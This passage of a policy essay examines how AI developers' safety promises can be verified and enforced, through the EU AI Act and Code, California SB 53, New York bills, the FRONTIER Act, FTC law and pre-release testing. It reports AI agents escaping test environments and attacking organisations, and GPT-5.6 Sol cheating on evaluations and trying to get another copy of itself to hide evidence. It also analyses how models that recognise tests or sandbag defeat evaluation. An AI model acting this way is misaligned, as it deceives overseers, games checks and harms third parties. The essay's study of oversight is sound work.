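The OECD, or a new body with members on both sides of the Pacific, would need a developer's logs and decision records to find out whether it had run its promised tests, and the developer could refuse to hand them over. A company that dislikes a request can also leave the Hiroshima framework. Meta and xAI have never joined, and the framework imposes no penalty for that. If membership were worth $50 million a year in government contracts, a company would tolerate inspections only while they cost it less than that, including losses from anything they might expose. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could take good reports into account when they buy or fund AI, which would make membership more valuable.

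A government can also make inspection compulsory, as many have done for chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must declare certain plants, including privately owned ones, and admit inspectors from the treaty's organisation in The Hague. In the United States, the government can seek a search warrant if an owner refuses. Inspectors then depend less on the company's consent, but they still need the consent of its home state. A government whose armed forces use a model might forbid the developer to show its records to foreigners, even if the developer were willing.

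Companies would also want to protect their secrets, particularly from inspectors from a rival's country. The chemical treaty offers some precedents. A state can reject individual inspectors in advance. If another state demands a special inspection of a suspicious site, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. Similarly, an AI inspector could read test logs and approval emails without seeing the model's weights.

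Rivals would need equal treatment too. If inspections delayed each launch by four weeks, a developer outside the system would gain four weeks on every competitor inside it. The OECD could not fix this alone, because its current rules exclude Chinese developers. Inspectors who chose their own targets might also be accused of favouring one country's companies. Selecting launches at random would help, much as assigning auditors at random in Gujarat kept polluters from choosing their own.

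In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on how to govern it. The panel's job is to assess published research on AI's risks and benefits, and its founding resolution gives it no power to inspect companies or demand their records.

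## The EU Code of Practice and American law: voluntary promises that regulators can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had powers over AI developers that the UN panel lacks. Under a 2024 law, the AI Act, it can demand their records, examine their models and fine them, working through its AI Office. A developer can show that it obeys the Act by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. California instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and can penalise them for departing from it.

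### What signing the Code changes

The AI Act binds a developer whether or not it signs the Code. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model is advanced enough for the Act to treat it as a "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to a summary of the rules by the certification company Nemko Digital.

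These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote the Code to spell out how a company could meet them. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), signatories can follow the Code to prove that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies. Breaking a promise in the Code isn't an offence in itself, but the company loses its simplest proof that it obeyed the Act, and the Commission can then enforce the underlying duty.

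The Commission has also made signing attractive. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised in its guidelines to trust signatories more, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Bertuzzi adds that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

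The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", so it has to prove in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign any of the Code, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in a statement reported by Euronews (2025) that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

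### Risk reports, outside evaluators and incidents

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories promised to do, and then a report on each model. The developer normally gives the report to the AI Office before putting the model on the European market. The report describes the risks, the test results and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public may see only a summary, but the regulator can later compare the developer's reasoning with what happened.

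Signatories also promise to have independent outsiders evaluate each model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already met the Code's standards, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, describes the use of outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act itself. The Act's article on these models requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not expressly require that outsiders do the work. Meta, which did not sign the Code, could therefore argue more easily than a signatory that its own staff are enough.

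The deadline for a first report on an incident depends on the harm:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved. This is a weakness if the company does not know what its models are doing.

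### From a question to a recall

The Commission usually begins with a request for information. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and may fine the company for ignoring it.

If the answers are inadequate, or if the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts issues a warning, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Christoph notes that the office can demand access to the model through its programming interface, and even to source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

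A company under scrutiny can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. If a developer offers to have outsiders test every new model for four weeks before release and the Commission accepts, the developer can no longer drop that promise when a competitor gets ahead.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

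Let *F* be the fine and *s* the chance that the regulator imposes it once a breach comes to light. A self-interested firm then keeps its promise when

*c* < *p* × (*L* + *s* × *F*)

In the earlier example, keeping the promise cost the developer $500 million and being caught breaking it cost $2 billion, so keeping it cost less only if the chance of discovery exceeded 25%. If the developer has $30 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine is $900 million. A regulator that always imposed the maximum would lower that threshold to 17%, but imposing it in only a fifth of cases would lower the threshold to 23%.

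Legal powers can also raise *p*, because a company must answer questions it could otherwise ignore. The AI Office has opened a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The office may not have enough people to use all of these powers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

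### The Commission's first requests

In May 2026, before the powers took effect, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to the most advanced models. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not given it access to the Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what the companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. A Commission spokesperson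 later said the Commission was also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

These requests followed two incidents in which models got out of their test environments. In July an agent running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, attributes this account to Euronews.

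On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A fine for failing to report cannot solve that problem by itself, although it gives companies a reason to monitor their agents more closely.

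On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so four months after gaining its powers it had not formally accused either company of anything. That is not unusually slow, since, as Christoph points out, the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, produced no fines in their first year.

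The Commission may also lack the legal power to act on the incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exempts the incidents. Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Which models were involved could matter, because the exemption is harder to claim for a model the company was already selling. If the lawyers are right, the Act applies too late to cover dangers that arise during training and testing, and Europe would need to change the law.

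### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with", and publish a safety framework. The Seoul commitments included much the same promise, but no attorney general could enforce them.

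The law also sets deadlines that outsiders can check. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it deploys the model, and a large developer's report must explain how far outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public may never see these summaries, but they cover models that public documents often omit.

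A developer may not mislead the public about whether it is following its framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is so small relative to the sums in the earlier example that one such penalty would lower the required chance of discovery only from 25% to 24.99%. The law is more likely to deter companies through the publicity of a lawsuit and the documents they would have to hand over.

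SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, as long as it explained why. The law increases what a company loses by breaking a promise, but what it loses by openly weakening one (*R* in the earlier condition) stays much the same.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

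OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a company has followed its own framework. The company treated the model, which writes software, as "High" risk for cybersecurity. Its framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had checked the Seoul frameworks, alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards and so violated SB 53 (Fortune, 2026).

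OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human direction. It conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the report released with the model.

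The disagreement is about whether high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards or the model must also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI needed the safeguards before release if cyber risk is enough, but otherwise only if GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) recommends the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A model can manage long tasks and still fall short of the autonomy OpenAI had in mind, so an outsider would need to see how OpenAI tested for autonomy to judge whether the model had it.

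The timing of OpenAI's clarification weakens its defence. If a company can decide what its framework means in a document released with the model, it can choose the reading that suits that launch. Such a clarification might also count as a material change to the framework, which would need a published justification. However, OpenAI disclosed its reading, and a company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to draw attention to the clause.

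OpenAI's good faith might not protect it completely. SB 53's good-faith exception covers a company's statements about its compliance, so an honest misreading could still leave OpenAI in breach of the duty to comply. But the Midas Project could not sue over the breach itself, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

The Midas Project needed only public documents to raise the issue, so someone was likely to discover it. The missing step was an independent reading of the framework before launch, when OpenAI could still have clarified the wording or added the safeguards.

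### Auditors in state law

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but has higher penalties for repeat violations. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

A bill in the New York State Senate (2026), S10373, would add an outside check. Every large frontier developer would have to hire a verifier each year to report on four matters:

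- whether the developer followed its framework, and any cases where it did not
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail
- whether the developer's redactions from published documents were lawful
- whether its statements about catastrophic risk conflict with what the verifier found

The second item would have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A verifier who noticed that a safeguard had two possible triggers could have asked OpenAI to choose between them before it released a model that met only one.

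Verifiers would get unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the job. They would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, and the attorney general could read the full report. The developer could not make payment depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial stake in the other. From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers accredited by the state.

These rules deal with only some of the problems that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. A New York developer would still choose and pay its own verifier, as Gujarat's plants did before the reforms, so a lenient verifier could win more business. The state office could respond by revoking accreditation or by restricting verifiers from later working for a developer, but someone would have to notice the leniency first. Random repeat checks like those in Gujarat would help detect it, but the bill's list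 of required regulations doesn't specifically include them.

Illinois SB 315 also relies on outside auditors, with annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let developers seek certification from private bodies approved by the state, and a certificate would help them defend against lawsuits over injury or damage. This could attract developers without a mandate, but lenient certifiers would weaken the pressure from liability. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

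### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply similar rules nationwide. Representative Jay Obernolte's text is dated 22 July 2026. The bill is not yet binding, and it will lapse if both houses do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would require large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are following it. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not satisfy the law with vague promises. A framework would also have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it.

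Very large developers would face a second examination, in which a licensed organisation would assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough. Homewood and colleagues call this an adequacy review, as distinct from a compliance review. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Under a literal reading, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits could pass with a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, since the expected loss is only $50 billion. This standard would protect the public from rare disasters only if regulators wrote stricter rules.

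The licensed organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix. This gives it a reason to be strict, which Gujarat's ordinary auditors lacked. It might also list every conceivable weakness to protect its licence, which would make serious warnings harder to find.

The bill would not fully settle disputes like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google had said its experimental releases were meant to gather feedback, so it could still argue that releasing the model to the public was not deployment.

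### When a broken promise is deception

The United States can also act against some broken promises without any AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices.

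Privacy policies are the closest precedent. Many American companies had no general legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC could bring a case against a company that published one and ignored it. The agency used the same approach against the video service Zoom in 2020, alleging that the company had exaggerated the strength of its encryption.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and the company faces penalties if it breaks the order. Facebook settled a privacy case this way in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. Breaking a voluntary promise can therefore lead to a very large penalty, but the process may take years.

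This law applies more clearly to some AI safety promises than to others. If a developer tells customers that outside experts tested a model and none did, the statement is false. A broken promise to test future models is harder to challenge as deceptive, because the company may have meant it at the time. The FTC would have a better case if the promise stayed on the company's website after managers had decided not to keep it.

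The agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails probably didn't choose it for its biological weapons testing. The agency would have a stronger case if a hospital had bought a model because of the developer's security promises. Promises made to governments, like those at Seoul, would be hard to enforce this way unless the company also used them to sell its products.

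The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers could produce such a case, but the agency would still have to identify a misleading statement and show that it was material. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and Virkkunen told ECO in November that several American states were already investigating.

### Do enforceable promises shrink?

Critics of these laws argue that companies will promise less if regulators can hold them to what they write. Even honest companies have a good reason to do so, because they can break a promise by accident. If a framework contains 30 specific steps and each has a 1% chance of an accidental lapse at any launch, the chance of at least one lapse is 26%. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished some evaluations three days late, which would be awkward under a law that penalises any departure from the framework. A cautious lawyer might advise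 the company to replace a deadline such as "within three months" with "regularly".

The evidence from company behaviour is mixed. Meta cited legal uncertainty as a reason for rejecting the EU Code, which supports the critics. xAI accepted the safety chapter but refused the transparency and copyright chapters, which is almost the opposite of what the critics would predict about safety. Most of the leading American developers signed the whole Code, although they knew that fines could begin a year later.

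Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The timing fits the critics' argument, but Anthropic cited competitors and the difficulty of measuring risk, which would have applied without the law. A better test of the argument would count the specific, dated promises in every company's framework before and after January 2026, and compare companies that SB 53 covers with those it does not.

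The risk that companies will commit to less is probably greater in California than in Europe. Under SB 53, the state largely enforces what a company chose to write, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. In the EU, a company that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under the AI Act and can expect more questions from regulators. Minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would bring American law closer to the EU's.

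Regulators could also discourage companies from being candid about danger. Virkkunen said that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is sensible advice, but a developer might respond by describing the danger more mildly. Outside evaluators can help by reporting risks that the company has a reason to play down.

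### Cost, secrecy and new competitors

Most of the companies these laws cover could easily afford an annual audit. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty would start at $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. For a company at that threshold, a $5 million audit would equal 0.5% of its AI spending. Duplication is the more serious problem, since one developer might have to submit different reports to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington. Christoph hopes an international network of government AI institutes can develop shared methods and documents, so that several regulators could use the same evidence.

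Developers also worry that regulators and auditors could leak their secrets. When journalists asked the Commission in May how it would protect a powerful model if it gained access, its spokesperson gave no specifics. To limit this risk, the New York bill would let the verifier see everything but keep trade secrets and security details out of the public summary, and would exempt the full report from the state's public records law. The public would then have to trust the verifier's judgement about what to leave out, so the summary needs to state clearly which promises the company broke.

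Rules that Google can afford might still keep new companies out of the market. Lawmakers have tried to avoid this with size thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up with $51 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would need a framework and an audit. It would not need the second examination, which applies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

Size thresholds can also exempt a company whose models are dangerous. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If training becomes much cheaper, a small developer could build a model as capable as today's best without having to publish a framework.

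## Testing models before release

The European Commission can demand access to a model, but the American and British government bodies that test models before release have no such power and test only what developers agree to send them.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often send CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a filter that blocks dangerous answers also hides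 the model's capabilities. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which featured in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet.

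AISI publishes many of its findings, but CAISI has become more secretive. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to the White House about these reports. The pause was not total, because AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But by November the American centre had no permanent head and had not resumed its regular assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. (The government had by then renamed it, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence".)

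### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a second route for government testing. Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

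A developer can ask whether the order covers a model it is working on. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered two would still comply with the order. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

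The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI would have preferred CAISI to have the main role because it wanted a civilian agency to oversee safety.

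The White House finished the detailed framework in August and briefed companies on it, but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

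Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the American centre, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the test without having the general ability. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because the White House could publish how long testing lasts and what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions. Until it does, outsiders can't check a company's claim that it follows the framework.

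### Who can delay a launch

Neither CAISI nor AISI can stop a company from releasing a model, and the June order, by its own terms, cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence. Even so, the American government delayed or interrupted two releases that month.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

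By 25 June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, two White House offices had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). CAISI did more testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

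The official was right about the law, but the government had just forced a rival's models off the market, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought the restrictions went too far and warned that they put America's lead at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). With CAISI's reports on pause, outsiders could not see what the testers had found and had little evidence for judging whether the delay was justified.

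### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

That June, METR, the nonprofit that also tracks safety frameworks, published its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family. METR was unusually open about the terms of the evaluation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that, by default, the company gives outside assessors only models that are ready for the public, with deeper access where a test needs it. METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests that OpenAI had removed its safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its coding software, results from other tests, information about incidents inside the company and answers to a risk questionnaire. METR used the model online and did not hold a copy.

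METR did not publish how many days it had for testing. This would be useful to know because a tester who is short of time may underestimate what a model can do. AISI has found that models can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power.

METR wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task would take a skilled person. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

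chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

Sol made *h* very hard to estimate because it cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On others it submitted unfinished work containing code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use for grading. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate depends on how one counts those attempts:

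| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for using a shortcut. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

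METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. If a safety framework had required extra safeguards above a horizon of 40 hours, whether Sol needed them would have depended on how cheating was counted. Other testers face the same difficulty. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on test scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

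### Permission to publish

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

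In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. In one of them, confidential information includes unreleased models, everything they produce, anything an assessor discovers by using them, and the terms of the contract. The assessor can publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing.

These terms matter most when a test goes badly. Suppose an assessor finds that an early checkpoint helps with cyberattacks, and the developer fixes the problem before launch. The assessor can repeat the test on the public model and report a good result, but the finding about the early checkpoint stays secret unless the developer agrees to publish it. If the developer refuses, the public never learns how close the company came to releasing a dangerous model, or whether staff were already using the early checkpoint.

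A right to block publication also makes published reports less informative. If ten tests produced six good results and four bad ones, and developers blocked three of the bad ones, the public would see seven reports, six of them good, and conclude that 86% of tests went well when the true figure is 60%. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI did this, but readers of other evaluations need to know whether the developer withheld anything.

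### What one test can establish

METR's post is good evidence that an outsider tested GPT-5.6 Sol and that the model behaved as reported in those tests. METR had the final checkpoint, so its results apply to the model OpenAI was about to sell. METR published them before the public launch, in time for customers to take them into account.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). AISI published its report on the model 25 days later, on 28 September. AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Customers deciding whether to use Astra during those 25 days did not have this result. OpenAI may have known of it before launch, because testers can share findings with a developer privately.

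A test of the final version cannot show what happened earlier or whether the developer followed its own procedures. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. An outsider who receives the model just before launch cannot repeat the earlier review, and by then employees may have used the model for weeks. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use, but METR could not independently verify that the list was complete.

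Testing an earlier checkpoint gives the developer more time to fix what the assessors find, but the company may then release something different. If assessors test version A in March and the company releases a further-trained version B in May, the assessors know only that A was safe. It would be best to test A in depth and then repeat the most important tests on B, but this takes more time and requires the company to ask the assessors back.

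Developers can also change a model or its filters after launch. Outsiders can test the current version without an invitation. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and in under 12 hours got information from each that could help with an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time and included too few trials to be statistically significant. Covert testers see what customers see, and a company can't prepare for them. But they don't get the raw chain of thought or a version without safeguards.

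### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test environments often contain clues, such as invented company names or a suspiciously neat task. In 2026, AISI found that an AI agent in an isolated test environment could identify the institute by name, infer the identity of one of the human operators and reconstruct part of the institute's research history.

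A model that recognises a test may behave normally, but the danger is that it behaves better than usual or hides an ability (which researchers call sandbagging). Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and testers give it 200 tasks. If it acts normally, the chance that they see no misbehaviour is 0.98^200, or about 2%, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than 2% of real tasks.

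If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, it misbehaves in only 0.2% of all tests, and the chance of a clean result rises to 0.998^200, or 67%. The testers would need about 2,000 tasks to be as confident as they were with 200. If the model recognised every test, no number of tasks would be enough.

Reading a model's chain of thought can help, because the model sometimes writes there that it suspects a test. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment in this way. OpenAI says it avoids training its models against their chains of thought, because that could teach them to conceal their intentions. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

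METR found Sol's visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported such conduct and would probably catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. It would worry more about a future model that appeared to behave well, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. The worry is more convincing than the reassurance, because catching a clumsy cheat is only weak evidence that a company could catch a careful one, and some of the incidents OpenAI reported already involved attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR thought that no ordinary pre-release test could settle the matter, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which embedded evaluators may get.

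OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Six days after releasing Astra, it updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Testing by invitation

Developers argue that outsiders get better access by invitation than they would otherwise. A company is more willing to share a model without safeguards if it has chosen the recipient and signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI adds that some experiments need equipment that few outsiders have. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as possible and asked outside assessors to review the method. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed the experiment in response. The company also says that it offers to pay assessors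 and that payment never depends on the results, but assessors who want to be invited again still have a reason to soften their criticism.

Careless testing can also do harm. On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber evaluation, and found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and tightened its security. AISI is one of the most experienced testers in the world, so developers are right to care who gets a model without its safeguards. METR also defends the present system, arguing that developers and assessors can try new kinds of testing more easily without a formal oversight relationship.

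Critics reply that a company can withdraw an invitation or make the test too short to be useful. Thirty days may be enough for automated hacking tests, but not for the long laboratory trials that Anthropic has used to study biological risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

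Testers can lose access for reasons unrelated to safety or their own conduct. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official explained that "they're American companies". The companies launched the models on 22 September, so any British test delayed beyond that date could not have influenced the launch.

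Developers could make their invitations to assessors more reliable without a new law. A company could promise each assessor a minimum number of days with the final model and let the assessor publish the testing dates, the model versions it received, and whether the company removed any findings. These disclosures would not reveal trade secrets, and they would show outsiders whether the assessor had a month to test thoroughly or only a rushed weekend.

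## The pauses and withheld releases of 2026: what outsiders could confirm

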